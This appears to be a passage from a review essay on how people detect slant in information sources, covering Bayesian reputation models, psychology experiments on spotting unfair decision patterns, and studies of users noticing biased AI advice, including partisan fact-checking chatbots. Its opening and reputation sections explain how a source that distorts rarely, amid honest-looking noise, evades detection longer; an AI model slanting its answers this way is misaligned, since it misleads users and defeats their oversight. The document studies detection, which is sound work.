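A checker with perfect information can make only one false ruling before it is exposed, however rarely it cheats. Suppose instead that the checker is 80% accurate and alters 20% of its rulings for B. By the time an audience that tracks the direction of errors reaches odds of 19 to 1 that the checker is slanted, it has altered about eight rulings. If it altered only 5% of its rulings for B, the audience would need about 1,160 rulings to reach the same odds, and the checker would have altered about 29. A patient source can therefore distort more rulings in total by distorting them less often, provided that honest sources also err.

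The delay also depends on how accurate the checkers' information is. In the next table, the slanted checker always alters 20% of its rulings for B:

| Honest checker's accuracy | Rulings needed, tracking right and wrong | Rulings needed, tracking direction too |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 50 | 28 |
| 90% | 100 | 45 |
| 80% | 280 | 80 |
| 60% | 3,550 | 137 |

Random error makes both audiences slower to detect a slant, but the one that tracks only accuracy can hardly detect it, because a slant barely lowers the accuracy of a source that is already often wrong. When a ruling has a 60% chance of being right, reversing it introduces a mistake 60% of the time and corrects one the other 40%. Reversing a tenth of all rulings therefore reduces accuracy only from 60% to 58%.

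Benabou and Laroque's opportunist is harder to catch than the slanted checker because the journalist lies in both directions, talking the asset down after good news and up after bad news. A checker who reversed 10% of all rulings, regardless of party, would also be right 74% of the time, but the errors would help A and B equally. The audience would then need 280 rulings whether or not it recorded the direction of the errors. Benabou and Laroque's result therefore applies most directly to self-serving distortion that favours no fixed side. A slant shows up in the direction of the errors, so it is as well hidden as their opportunist only from people who don't look at direction.

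Mathevet and colleagues analyse distortion that always goes one way. A health agency knows whether the risk of infection is high or low and wants the public to take precautions either way. The public suspects that the agency is strategic but thinks it might instead follow a fixed rule that produces some unnecessary warnings. Suppose the risk is high a quarter of the time. People then have reason to heed warnings as long as the agency issues them in less than a third of low-risk periods. In the equilibrium best for the agency, a very patient strategic agency issues false warnings at close to that limit.

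The public takes longer to detect this when it expects more unnecessary warnings from the rule-following agency. If the rule produces them in 20% of low-risk periods, the public needs about 60 such periods to reach odds of 19 to 1, compared with about 1,140 if the rule produces them in 30%. The strategic agency eventually loses its reputation in both cases. While its reputation is good enough, though, it issues a warning in every period and the public still complies.

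### Careless or slanted?

The examples so far assume that the audience knows how often an honest source errs. A new user of a chatbot doesn't know this, so a poor record could mean that the chatbot is slanted or that it is honest but less accurate than expected. An honest checker with 74% accuracy has the same error rate as the slanted checker, so an audience that tracks only right and wrong could never tell them apart. An audience that also tracks the direction of the errors needs about 111 rulings to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the checker is slanted rather than honest, compared with 80 when it knew that honest checkers were right 80% of the time.

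People seem to doubt the quality of their information. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident about how their signals were produced. This doubt can reinforce existing opinions even in someone who reasons perfectly. If a user thinks a claim is probably true and sees a source deny it, they have reason to trust the source less as well as to lower their belief in the claim.

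People also learn about a source's accuracy and its slant under different conditions. In the model of *Good Lies* (2019), a decision maker consults an expert whose ability and bias are both unknown. The decision maker learns only about ability if every expert reports truthfully, but also learns about bias if biased experts sometimes misreport. Truthful reports improve current decisions but can leave the decision maker worse at choosing whom to rely on later.

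In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) go further and assume that readers never learn the truth. Each period brings a new question, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. Readers compare the source's report with a conclusion they draw from their own reasoning or experience. They know that their own conclusions are noisy but are certain that they are unbiased.

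Accuracy in this model is the correlation between a report and the truth. Slant is the correlation between a report and one side's party line, apart from any connection between the party line and the truth. Let α and β be the source's accuracy and slant, and a and b those of the reader's own reasoning. If the reader knows a, then after many periods the model's formulas give

perceived accuracy = α + (b / a) β.

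Over enough questions, a reader with no bias (b = 0) learns the source's true accuracy, however noisy the reader's own reasoning is, because the noise averages out. A small bias doesn't average out, and noise magnifies its effect because the formula divides b by a.

Suppose a reader's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a slant of 0.1. A neutral source has an accuracy of 0.7, and a source that shares the reader's slant has an accuracy of 0.5 and a slant of 0.6. The reader correctly rates the neutral source at 0.7 but rates the slanted one at 0.5 + (0.1/0.2) × 0.6 = 0.8, and so trusts the slanted source more. If the reader had an accuracy of 0.8 and the same slant, they would rate the slanted source at only 0.575.

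Random error in the reader's judgment also leads them to misjudge the slants. If the party line is public, the reader notices that their own conclusions tend to agree with it and infers that the party is often right. Given that belief, the slanted source appears to have a slant of only 0.23, while the neutral one appears to lean 0.40 towards the other side. More data would not help, since these are the beliefs the reader reaches after unlimited experience.

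The assumption that readers are certain of their own neutrality is strong, but Gentzkow and colleagues find that the result also holds for readers who admit they may be biased, as long as they believe any bias is small. They also find that following several sources with different slants may reduce disagreement between readers, leave it unchanged or increase it.

### Checking one source against another

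In Benabou and Laroque's model, investors can judge the journalist only by past announcements. Barbosa (2011), in *Manipulation and Information Acquisition*, points out that investors can also compare an announcement with other current information, and gives investors in the model a second, independent signal. The asset's price then depends on both the announcement and the signal. Because the manipulator's private information tends to agree with the investors' signal, a truthful announcement is more profitable than it would be without that signal. Even a source that will never make another announcement, and so has no future reputation to protect, may therefore be honest.

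A second source also helps an audience that never finds out who was right. Suppose the audience compares the slanted fact-checker with an independent, honest one that is also right 80% of the time. The two disagree in about 36% of disputes. The slanted checker favours A in 64% of those disagreements, whereas two honest checkers would each favour A in half of theirs. The audience can reach odds of 19 to 1 after about 207 disputes by tracking only the direction of the disagreements. That is more than the 80 rulings needed when the truth is known, but fewer than tracking right and wrong would require.

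The comparison can reveal a slant only if the second source does not share it. If both checkers altered 20% of their rulings for B, their disagreements would split evenly and the audience would see nothing wrong. Two chatbots that had learned the same slant from similar training text would both pass this test.

Regulators have tried both remedies on financial analysts. A 2003 settlement required ten leading US investment banks to fund $432.5 million of independent research and distribute it alongside their own. It also imposed penalties and separated the banks' research from their investment banking. Barbosa cites later studies that found less conflict of interest but also less informative recommendations, and a widespread move from five ratings to three. Barbosa attributes this to the banks' fear of being punished for honest mistakes, which are less likely with fewer ratings. A regulator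 that punishes a bad record can't be sure whether manipulation or bad luck caused it.

Judging a source by the direction of its rulings can give even an unbiased source a reason to misreport. In the fact-checking example, every ruling for B lowers the odds of a slant towards A by the same factor, whether the ruling is right or wrong. An unbiased checker that cared about its reputation could therefore gain by ruling for B against its own evidence. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants may still lie to avoid seeming biased, and that if the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information.

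### A slant with no strategy behind it

A chatbot that acquired its slant in training may not be trying to deceive anyone. The calculations for the slanted fact-checker hold whether it alters rulings on purpose or learned the slant from its data, because Bayes' rule uses only the probabilities of each report.

Whether a slant is strategic affects how it behaves over time. A strategic source distorts less when its reputation is in danger and may exploit a high reputation by distorting more. A slant that doesn't respond to reputation produces evidence at a steady rate, so it should be easier to establish from a long record. But the audience's suspicion won't reduce it unless the developer responds by retraining the model. Model updates also raise the exception that Law identified in Benabou and Laroque's work, a source whose type can change, so even a long record may not establish whether the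 model is slanted.

The models also assume that audiences know more than chatbot users often do. Audiences learn the truth after every report, except where readers have only their own reasoning or a second source to go by, while chatbot users often never learn which answers were wrong. Most of the models also assume that the audience knows how reliable its evidence is. Deb and Ishii (2025) study reputations without that assumption. In their example, a firm that invests honestly in green products and submits to reliable labelling may struggle to convince consumers who don't trust the labels. Similarly, the developer of an unslanted chatbot could struggle to convince users who don't trust a sound audit.

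## Experiments on spotting unfair patterns in human decisions

The audiences in those models draw every conclusion a record allows. To test how well real people do this, psychologists have shown them decisions about pay, hiring or dismissal and asked whether the decision-maker was unfair. The researchers invent the decisions, so they know the right answer and can vary how they present the evidence while keeping the unfairness the same.

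### One case at a time or all at once

Faye Crosby and colleagues ran an influential early experiment of this kind in 1986. According to Brake, in *Perceiving Subtle Sexism*, male college students read about a company and judged whether it discriminated against women. Some read the material case by case, and others saw it all at once. Those who read it case by case perceived less discrimination.

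Crosby's explanation is that people find an innocent reason for each case. A company might set salaries by job level, seniority, education and a rating of motivation. Suppose a woman earns $4,000 less than a man at the same level who has two more years of service but a worse motivation rating. A reader can't tell whether the difference is fair and may assume that seniority accounts for it. Education might explain the next pair, and motivation the one after that. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but a reader who sees all the pairs together notices that the women consistently earn less, though the explanation changes from pair to pair.

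Both groups of students had the same evidence, so the unfair pattern was hidden by how they interpreted it rather than by statistical noise. Small differences in qualifications obscured the pattern, as random errors might in a chatbot. Crosby did not think the effect depended on prejudice, and wrote that it operated among "the 'nice guys' as surely as among the villains".

Brake mentions no comparison company that paid women fairly, and without one, the experiment can't distinguish sensitivity from response threshold. The problem is common in this field. Jakob and colleagues note that most studies present only a few scenarios, often just one, and rarely include any without evidence of discrimination.

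Outside the laboratory, people mostly learn about decisions case by case. Brake points out that employees usually know their own salary and perhaps a few others, and see figures for the whole organisation only if they sue. In a 1978 study of 400 workers, women reported no more grievances than men and were just as satisfied with their jobs, even though there was objective evidence of discrimination against them. A lack of salary comparisons may not be the only reason, since Brake also cites research on people's belief that the world is fair and their reluctance to blame a particular person.

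The law has sometimes assumed that victims recognise discrimination at once. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the 180-day period for bringing a pay claim began with the original decision, when an employee might have had only one salary as evidence. Congress changed the rule in 2009.

### Unfair pay in the right order

People may miss a slant even in a complete set of figures if they have to do a calculation to find it. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, Rutte and colleagues (1994) gave participants the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an imaginary company that underpaid one sex relative to its qualifications. Participants easily noticed the underpayment when the better-qualified sex had the lower salary within a department (which the researchers call "ordinal inequity"), but found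 it harder to notice when the better-qualified sex still had the higher salary.

Suppose one point of qualification is normally worth $3,000 in salary. In one department the women are one point ahead of the men but earn $1,000 less. In another they are three points ahead and earn $5,000 more. In both departments the women earn $4,000 less than their qualifications predict. A reader can notice the first shortfall by comparing the men's and women's qualifications and salaries, but can notice the second only after working out from other departments how much a point is worth.

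A fact-checking chatbot could have either kind of slant. If party B's posts are false less often than party A's but the chatbot rejects more of B's, something is plainly wrong. If it rejects fewer of B's posts, but still too many given B's better record, the ranking looks right, and only someone who knows how often each party's posts are false can find the slant.

Rutte and Messick (1996), in *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, confirmed in two further experiments that the amount and format of information affect how fair people think salaries are. They suggested that this is caused by a bias in how people take in the figures and a bias in how they explain them. Random error could add to the first bias by making the figures harder to summarise, and to the second by giving people another way to explain a discrepancy.

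### Seeing only one side of the outcome

People also misjudge fairness when they see only the successful candidates or only the unsuccessful ones. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments on this. In one, 448 Americans read about a school principal who hired half of the applicants. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as well qualified as the men. Some participants learned that 20% of the people hired were women, and others that 20% of those rejected were women. Either figure implies the other, and together they show that the principal treated the sexes alike.

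Participants who saw the figures for hired applicants thought the principal discriminated against women, with an average rating of 5.64 on a scale whose midpoint was 5. Participants who saw the figures for rejected applicants thought the same principal discriminated against men, with an average of 4.53. Hsee and Li argue that people ignore the figures they are not shown and compare the ones they see with an even split. When the researchers asked a separate sample what share of women would be ideal, the median answer was 50%, even though women were only a fifth of the applicants.

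Their model puts this in two equations, where k stands for everything else that affects the judgment:

judged discrimination against the minority, seeing those hired = 50% − (minority share of those hired) + k

judged discrimination against the minority, seeing those rejected = (minority share of those rejected) − 50% + k

If the employer hires half the applicants, the two judgments differ by 100% minus twice the minority's share of the applicants. The gap is 60 percentage points when the minority is 20% of the pool and zero when the pool is evenly split.

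The experiments support the direction of this prediction better than its size. The model predicts a larger gap with a 10% minority than with a 20% minority, but the one scenario with a 10% minority produced a gap of 0.80 points on the rating scale, compared with 1.11 and 1.46 in the two scenarios with a 20% minority. The scenarios also differed in the groups and decisions involved, so they are not a clean test of the formula.

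The same habit can hide a real slant. In another experiment, a firm laid off half of a workforce that was 30% Southerners and 70% Northerners. In one version, half of the employees who kept their jobs were Southerners, which means the firm kept 83% of its Southerners and only 36% of its Northerners. Participants who saw the composition of the remaining workforce gave an average rating of 5.51, where higher numbers mean discrimination against Southerners. If the midpoint was again 5, they missed a large slant in favour of Southerners and leaned slightly towards seeing discrimination against them.

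Participants did respond to the firm's actual conduct. When only 10% of those who kept their jobs were Southerners, the average rating rose to 8.07. Changing the real slant moved ratings by more than two points, compared with 1 to 1.5 points for changing which side people saw.

Like the participants who saw only the rejected applicants, someone who sees only the posts a chatbot has rejected can mistake an uneven pool for a slant. Hsee and Li's participants had exact totals with no random errors, so noise can't explain their mistakes.

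### Flagging individual decisions

In the experiments so far, people gave a single verdict on a company, a firm or a principal. Jakob and colleagues asked each participant to judge 256 decisions, some just and some unjust, so they could measure sensitivity and response threshold separately.

Participants imagined a company in which a panel of supervisors awards pay rises on the basis of three performance scores. They first learned how the panel normally decides by predicting its decisions for a series of anonymous employees from their scores, seeing the answer each time, until they got 18 out of 20 consecutive predictions right. Nobody told them the rule, which was that an employee deserves a rise if the three scores average more than 3.5.

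The researchers then told participants there had been complaints about biased decisions and asked them to flag any that might be biased. Each case showed an employee's name, portrait and scores along with the panel's decision. Half the employees were women. Every employee's average score was close to the cut-off, so the unjust decisions were not obvious.

Study 1 recruited 247 participants through the online platform Prolific, all White native English speakers aged 19 to 49. The panel made 64 unjust decisions, all of which favoured men over women. It refused a rise to half of the 64 women who deserved one and gave a rise to half of the 64 men who did not. The direction count formula gives z = 64/√64 = 8, so this slant was far from statistically hidden. Six unjust decisions in the same direction would have been enough for significance, and an observer would have seen that many after about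 24 cases.

Participants' average sensitivity, d′, was 1.66, and their average threshold was 0.15, which means they were slightly reluctant to flag decisions. Someone with those values would flag about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones, or 48 correct flags and 31 false ones over the whole task. That is a respectable result for cases so close to the cut-off.

This d′ measures how well people recognise unjust decisions, and is only weak evidence of whether they see the slant. A decision counted as unjust if it broke the rule about scores, so a participant who never looked at the names or portraits could have done just as well. In Study 5, another 243 people made the pay decisions themselves, without seeing the panel's decisions or hearing anything about bias. When the researchers compared those choices with the decisions the panel would have made, d′ was 1.89.

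These participants were also fairly persistent, so a casual observer might do worse. The task took about 50 minutes, anyone who failed a comprehension check twice had to stop, and 39.5% of the women and 23.8% of the men who began Study 1 did not finish.

### Which way the mistakes went

At the end, the researchers asked participants about the panel as a whole to find out whether they had noticed the slant itself. Participants rated the panel's gender bias from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no bias, higher numbers meant bias against women and lower numbers meant bias against men. They also rated how often the panel had unfairly refused or awarded rises to women and to men, from 0 (never) to 6 (always).

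Study 2 compared a panel like the one in Study 1 with its mirror image, which favoured women to the same degree. In Study 3, the panel made 96 unjust decisions, 48 in each direction, so it had a high rate of random error and no slant. The frequency columns below show the average rating for the two kinds of mistake that fit each description.

| Panel | Unjust decisions | Perceived frequency of mistakes that hurt women or helped men | Perceived frequency of mistakes that helped women or hurt men | Rated gender bias |
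|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted against women | 64 to 0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.01 |
| Slanted against men | 0 to 64 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.62 |
| No slant | 48 to 48 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.24 |

Participants noticed the direction of both slants, but the one that matched the stereotype looked much stronger to them. Its average rating was 1.01 points from neutral, compared with 0.38 for an equally strong slant against men.

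The unslanted panel helps explain the difference. Its rating of 2.24 suggests that people start by expecting some bias against women. Measured from that rating, the slant against women moved ratings by 0.77 and the slant against men moved them by 0.62. People may therefore have learned almost equally well from both slanted panels, but the evidence of a slant against men had to overcome their initial expectation. This comparison is approximate because Study 3 was a separate experiment with 50% more unjust decisions.

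Observers' own mistakes also make a slant harder to see. The panel that was slanted against women never gave a woman an undeserved rise, yet participants rated the frequency of such decisions at 2.20 out of 6, probably in part because of false alarms, in which they mistook just decisions for unjust ones. If false alarms were equally common for every kind of just decision, a typical participant would have flagged about 69 decisions that seemed to hurt women or help men, and ten that seemed to do the opposite. Those flagged decisions would still have shown a strong slant against women, but participants remembered a much weaker one.

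Study 3 is also relevant to the idea that random errors lead people to suspect a slant. Participants rated its panel as only slightly biased, even though more than a third of the panel's decisions were unjust. But the study had no version in which the panel made few or no mistakes, so the slight bias people perceived could have come from the errors or from what they already believed about pay.

Expectations also had a small effect on which decisions participants flagged. When the panel was slanted against women, participants needed slightly less evidence to flag a refusal to a woman or an award to a man. The shift was about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to change the share of unjust decisions they flagged by roughly three percentage points. It almost vanished when the panel was slanted against men. In Study 3, which could test this, participants were no better at telling just decisions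 from unjust ones when the case fitted the stereotype, so the expectation had changed only how much evidence they needed to flag a decision.

In a larger shift, participants flagged refusals more readily than awards, whether or not the decision was just. Those who made the decisions themselves in Study 5 also tended to grant rises in doubtful cases. Participants may therefore have flagged refusals because these conflicted more often with their own generous judgment, rather than because harm made them suspect discrimination. Similarly, a chatbot user who gives party A the benefit of the doubt will see more apparent mistakes in verdicts against A, even without any theory about the chatbot's politics.

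### A pattern that nobody expected

Study 4 gives the most informative result on hidden slants. In it, 240 people judged a panel that placed trainees in one of two departments. The departments had equal pay and similar reputations, and the scores showed which one suited each trainee better. As in Study 1, 64 of the 256 decisions broke the rule and followed a strict pattern by sex. All the misplaced women went to one department and all the misplaced men to the other.

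Participants were good at finding the mistakes. Their d′ of 2.18 and average threshold correspond to flagging 82% of the wrong placements and 10% of the right ones. Under the same assumption about false alarms as before, a typical participant flagged about 65 decisions that fitted the pattern and seven that did not.

But they barely noticed the pattern. When asked how often each kind of mistake had occurred, they gave average ratings of about 2.9 both to the kinds that appeared throughout the record and to the kinds that never occurred. Jakob and colleagues report a standardised difference of d = 0.16 between the two, compared with 1.21 for the pay panel slanted against women. Judging by the published averages, the difference was probably even smaller than 0.16. Participants rated the placement panel's gender bias 2.18 on average, close to neutral.

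People can therefore identify most of a decision-maker's mistakes and still not see what the mistakes have in common. Each participant had in effect collected the data for a direction count, which would have come out at about nine to one, but had no reason to do the count. Jakob and colleagues suggest that stereotypes draw attention to certain combinations, such as a woman and a refusal, and so help people learn how often they occur. That would not have helped here, because nobody has a stereotype about which of two equally good departments women end up in.

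If that is right, users should notice a chatbot's political slant more easily than a slant they have never thought about. Many people already suspect chatbots of partisanship. The models in Facchini's audit favored founders from elite universities, but far fewer people would think to check for that, no matter how many of a model's investment decisions they saw.

Study 4 has two weaknesses as evidence for this, both because neither department was better and so the pattern favoured nobody. First, participants who rated the panel as unbiased may have meant, correctly, that it had treated women and men equally badly. The frequency ratings avoid this problem because participants were asked only what happened. Second, people may pay less attention to a pattern that doesn't particularly harm any group, which could affect even these ratings.

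The researchers also worded the instructions differently, mentioning complaints about biased decisions in the pay version and about erroneous decisions in the placement version. Someone looking for bias has a reason to compare women with men, while someone looking for errors can judge each case separately by its scores. The wording alone might account for much of the result, but the researchers did not test it separately from the stereotype and the harm. If it does, the study is more relevant to chatbots, because a user who thinks of a chatbot as error-prone is also looking for errors.

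Other experiments support the role of expectation but cast some doubt on the attention explanation. In *The Influence of Prototypicality on the Perception of systemic Discrimination*, Heineck reports that people perceived more discrimination when it matched the typical case, whether they saw a summary (38 participants) or the decisions one after another (72 participants). A further experiment with 220 participants used non-human stimuli so that Heineck could create expectations and moral attitudes from scratch. Expectation affected how much discrimination people perceived, but morality had no significant effect.

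Heineck induced the expectation in some participants before they saw the evidence and in others afterwards, and found no significant difference between the two groups. If expectations worked only by directing attention to the evidence as people saw it, creating them afterwards should have had little effect. The finding fits better with people using expectations to interpret what they remember. But a non-significant result from 220 people can't exclude an effect of attention, and both processes could contribute.

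People given a summary also do not judge by the numbers alone. *Beyond the incident* (Heineck and Deutsch, 2024) reports six experiments on repeated discrimination. Participants perceived more discrimination when the victims had little control over their situation, and this effect was significant when the evidence came in a table but not when it came as a sequence. Participants who believed more strongly that the existing social system is fair perceived less discrimination. People given a complete table of a chatbot's errors might similarly disagree about whether it shows a slant.

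None of these experiments varied the amount of random error while keeping the slant the same. In Jakob and colleagues' studies, the unjust decisions either all followed one pattern or were perfectly balanced, whereas most real records contain a mixture. It is unknown whether participants who recognised a slant in 64 one-sided decisions would still have recognised it if the panel had also made 96 balanced ones. In a sign test, the expected z for that mixture is 64/√160, or about 5, so the statistical evidence would still be strong and any failure to notice the slant would be psychological.

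Jakob and colleagues propose a version of their task that would measure sensitivity to the slant itself, which the d′ of 1.66 does not measure. Participants would see the past decisions of many decision-makers, some slanted and some not, and would judge each decision-maker rather than each decision. The researchers could vary the number of past decisions shown and the strength of the slant.

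## Experiments on noticing biased AI advice

Participants in the pay and placement experiments only had to judge the panel. People who use an AI system also act on its answers, so a slant can influence them even if they do not notice it. Experiments on AI advice can therefore measure both detection (whether people notice the slant) and reliance (how far they follow the advice), but most measure only reliance. In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenters scripted the AI's errors and so knew the true pattern.

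### Skewed data and skewed performance

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar directly tested whether people notice AI bias in three online experiments with 769 participants. They built 12 versions of a prototype AI system that classifies facial expressions, showed participants some of the faces used to train it, and asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the designs. In the first experiment, happy faces were mostly white and sad faces mostly Black. The second left out a racial group, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions. The third compared these arrangements with their opposites and with one in which race and emotion were unrelated.

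Most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias. Sundar said they missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". The images contained little noise that could hide it. But answering the question also required inference, because someone could see that the happy faces were white and still not realise that a system trained on them might misread happy Black faces.

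In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), participants mostly began to perceive bias when the system performed worse for one race, classifying white faces well and misreading Black ones. The abstract concludes that people judge bias by performance and that training data is a poor cue. This is encouraging for chatbot users, who see answers but not training data. However, if the system had also misread many white faces, the contrast would have been smaller, and people might have attributed the errors to general inaccuracy instead of bias.

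Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. This suggests they were more sensitive to that pattern, because if they had just been more willing to report bias, they would have suspected the other image sets too.

### Knowing how often an AI errs

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave 86 medical students a simple diagnostic task. Each image showed a tissue sample of dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. Half the students saw an AI recommendation with each of 60 images. The AI was right about 50 and wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. For each student, these errors were either all false positives or all false negatives.

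The AI had an error rate of 17% and no random error. All ten of its errors were in the same direction, so counting errors by direction would easily establish the slant statistically (z = 3.2). Yet students using the AI misclassified 35% of the images it got wrong, compared with 1% for students working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, its former users still misclassified 26% of images of that kind, again compared with 1%. They trusted medical AI no less than the other students did, and those who had followed more of the bad advice tended to rate the system as more accurate.

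The researchers asked whether students had detected any errors but did not report the answers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reported such answers for a similar task in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. In the last two, between 81% and 93% of each AI-assisted group said they had detected errors. On average, they estimated the error rate at 19% to 24%, close to the true 17%. Yet in the third experiment, AI users misclassified about a third of the images on which the AI was wrong, while people without AI misclassified 4% of them.

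Most participants therefore knew roughly how many mistakes the AI made, but many still accepted them. Individuals varied widely, which suggests that some rejected nearly all the bad advice and others took most of it. In the first experiment, the group with the most accurate estimate of the error rate also followed the most bad advice.

Vicente and Matute did not ask whether participants knew that all the errors concerned one kind of image. Someone could have correctly estimated the error rate at 17% while believing the errors were random. A chatbot user could also estimate the error rate accurately but mistake systematic errors for random ones.

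### Warnings

The same three experiments tested whether a warning makes people less likely to follow biased advice. In the first, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second and third used a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

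| Experiment | Information | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | none | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | none | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | none | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | general warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the first, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. In the third, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Once it was off, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI, and warned participants did not. This is weak evidence that the warning reduced errors, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly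 from each other.

These results give some support to the prediction that visible errors make people more careful. A warning that an AI is fallible conveys much the same information as seeing it make random mistakes, and in two experiments such a warning led people to accept fewer slanted mistakes. However, the general warning also mentioned bias, so the mention of fallibility alone may not explain its effect.

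Checking the AI's advice was also unusually easy, because participants could look at each image and apply a simple rule. Someone who doubts a chatbot's verdict on a politician's claim has to look for evidence elsewhere. The results also do not show that warned participants became better at telling bad advice from good. They still classified nearly all the other images correctly, but people without AI could do that too, so participants could have done just as well by ignoring every recommendation.

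### Bias and noise of equal size

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared systematic and random errors in the same task. In each round, 120 participants watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. Then, before seeing an algorithm's answer, they decided how much weight to give it relative to their own.

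Each participant worked with three algorithms for 30 rounds each. One was always correct. Another overestimated rightward movement by an average of 25 percentage points. The third's estimates varied randomly around the truth, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The last two had the same average absolute error, so someone who tracked only the size of the errors could not have told them apart.

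The biased algorithm shifted people's own estimates to the right. Their average bias was 2.7 points while they worked with it, compared with 0.6 beforehand and 1.2 with the noisy algorithm. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of rounds. Their bias averaged 5.0 points and grew by about one point per block.

Participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence on them. They thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more, although the two effects were equally large. Their ratings of the biased and noisy algorithms' influence did not differ significantly. These results show that people can misjudge how much a slant affects them. They do not show that participants failed to notice the slant, because participants were asked how much the algorithms had influenced them, not in which direction the algorithms erred.

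Glickman and Sharot do not describe an algorithm that combined bias with noise. Random errors with a standard deviation of 30 points would not have statistically hidden the 25-point bias. Over 30 rounds, the average error would have a standard error of 30/√30, or 5.5 points, so the bias would be about 4.6 standard errors from zero. A five-point bias would have been well hidden because it would be less than one standard error from zero.

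Another experiment by Glickman and Sharot shows how noise can enlarge a slant. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

To find out why, the researchers trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, both with 53% marked sad. The network's bias stayed at three points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it labeled every group of faces sad when they were otherwise random. Random labels give a network nothing to learn from the faces, so it makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label.

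Random error in human judgments can therefore hide a slant that becomes obvious in a model trained on them. Detecting a three-point slant with 80% power takes about 2,180 judgments, while detecting a 15-point slant takes about 87. The larger slant also spread to people. Participants who saw the network's answers went from calling 50% of the sets sad to calling 61% sad in the last block, while those who saw other people's answers showed no such change.

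### Moderate and obvious slants

In a hiring study at the University of Washington, 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview, with and without recommendations from a simulated language model. Four candidates were equally qualified; two were white and two were either Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the study's purpose. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased (at rates taken from real models) or severely biased (only candidates of one race).

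Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, they favoured whichever group it did. With a severely biased AI, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, concluded that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The roughly 10% of choices that went against the severely biased AI might show that some people noticed the bias, but they might also reflect ordinary disagreement about candidates.

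Because the four candidates were equally good, a participant could defend almost any single recommendation, much as readers of Crosby's salary figures could explain each pair. The slant was visible only across several choices, and each participant had just four trials, including one without AI, so few could have had enough evidence to detect a moderate slant. Moderate bias was also both weaker and less consistent than severe bias, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of noise.

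People can recognise a slant and still follow the advice. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots configured to lean left or right. Each bot drew on news outlets from one side and was instructed to convey that side's principles. Most participants correctly perceived the lean.

Participants had plenty of help recognising a bot's slant. Before using it, they saw a list of its typical sources, such as *The Guardian* or Breitbart, and coloured badges in its answers marked each source as left or right. An ordinary chatbot's slanted errors have no such labels. Recognising that a bot leans left is also easier than noticing that its mistakes help the left.

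Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after consulting a bot. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point when the bot called it true and fell by about one point when the bot called it false. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points when the bot called it true. The perceived political distance between user and bot had little effect on these changes.

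That reliance was not unreasonable, because following the bots usually helped. They gave correct verdicts on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the bot and the kind of headline. He and colleagues did not control which verdicts were wrong, so they could not test whether users would have noticed mistakes that consistently favoured one party.

### When errors in one task affect another

A user who catches a chatbot misdating photographs might trust it less on politics. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) found this kind of spillover between tasks. Its 611 participants played farmers who forecast how much water two crops needed. They received a useful rule for one crop and had to work out the other themselves. They could make each forecast themselves or delegate it to an AI.

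When the AI made systematic errors about the harder crop, people delegated the easier crop to it less often, even though the AI's forecasts for that crop were as good as possible. Delegation fell from 46% to 35% in one version of the experiment and from 52% to 41% in another. This is good evidence that an AI's errors in one task can make people warier of it in another.

The effect sometimes went the other way, with people delegating the harder crop more often when the AI made systematic errors about the easier one. The same chatbot mistakes might therefore make users either doubt its political verdicts or rely on them more, depending on how well they think they could judge the claims themselves. Participants had unusually good information, including tables and graphs of the AI's past errors and ten practice rounds with feedback.

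People's general assumptions about AI may explain the spillover. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This assumption could make a slant easier or harder to notice, because someone who sees a chatbot get dates wrong may distrust its political answers, while someone who sees it get dates right may trust them.

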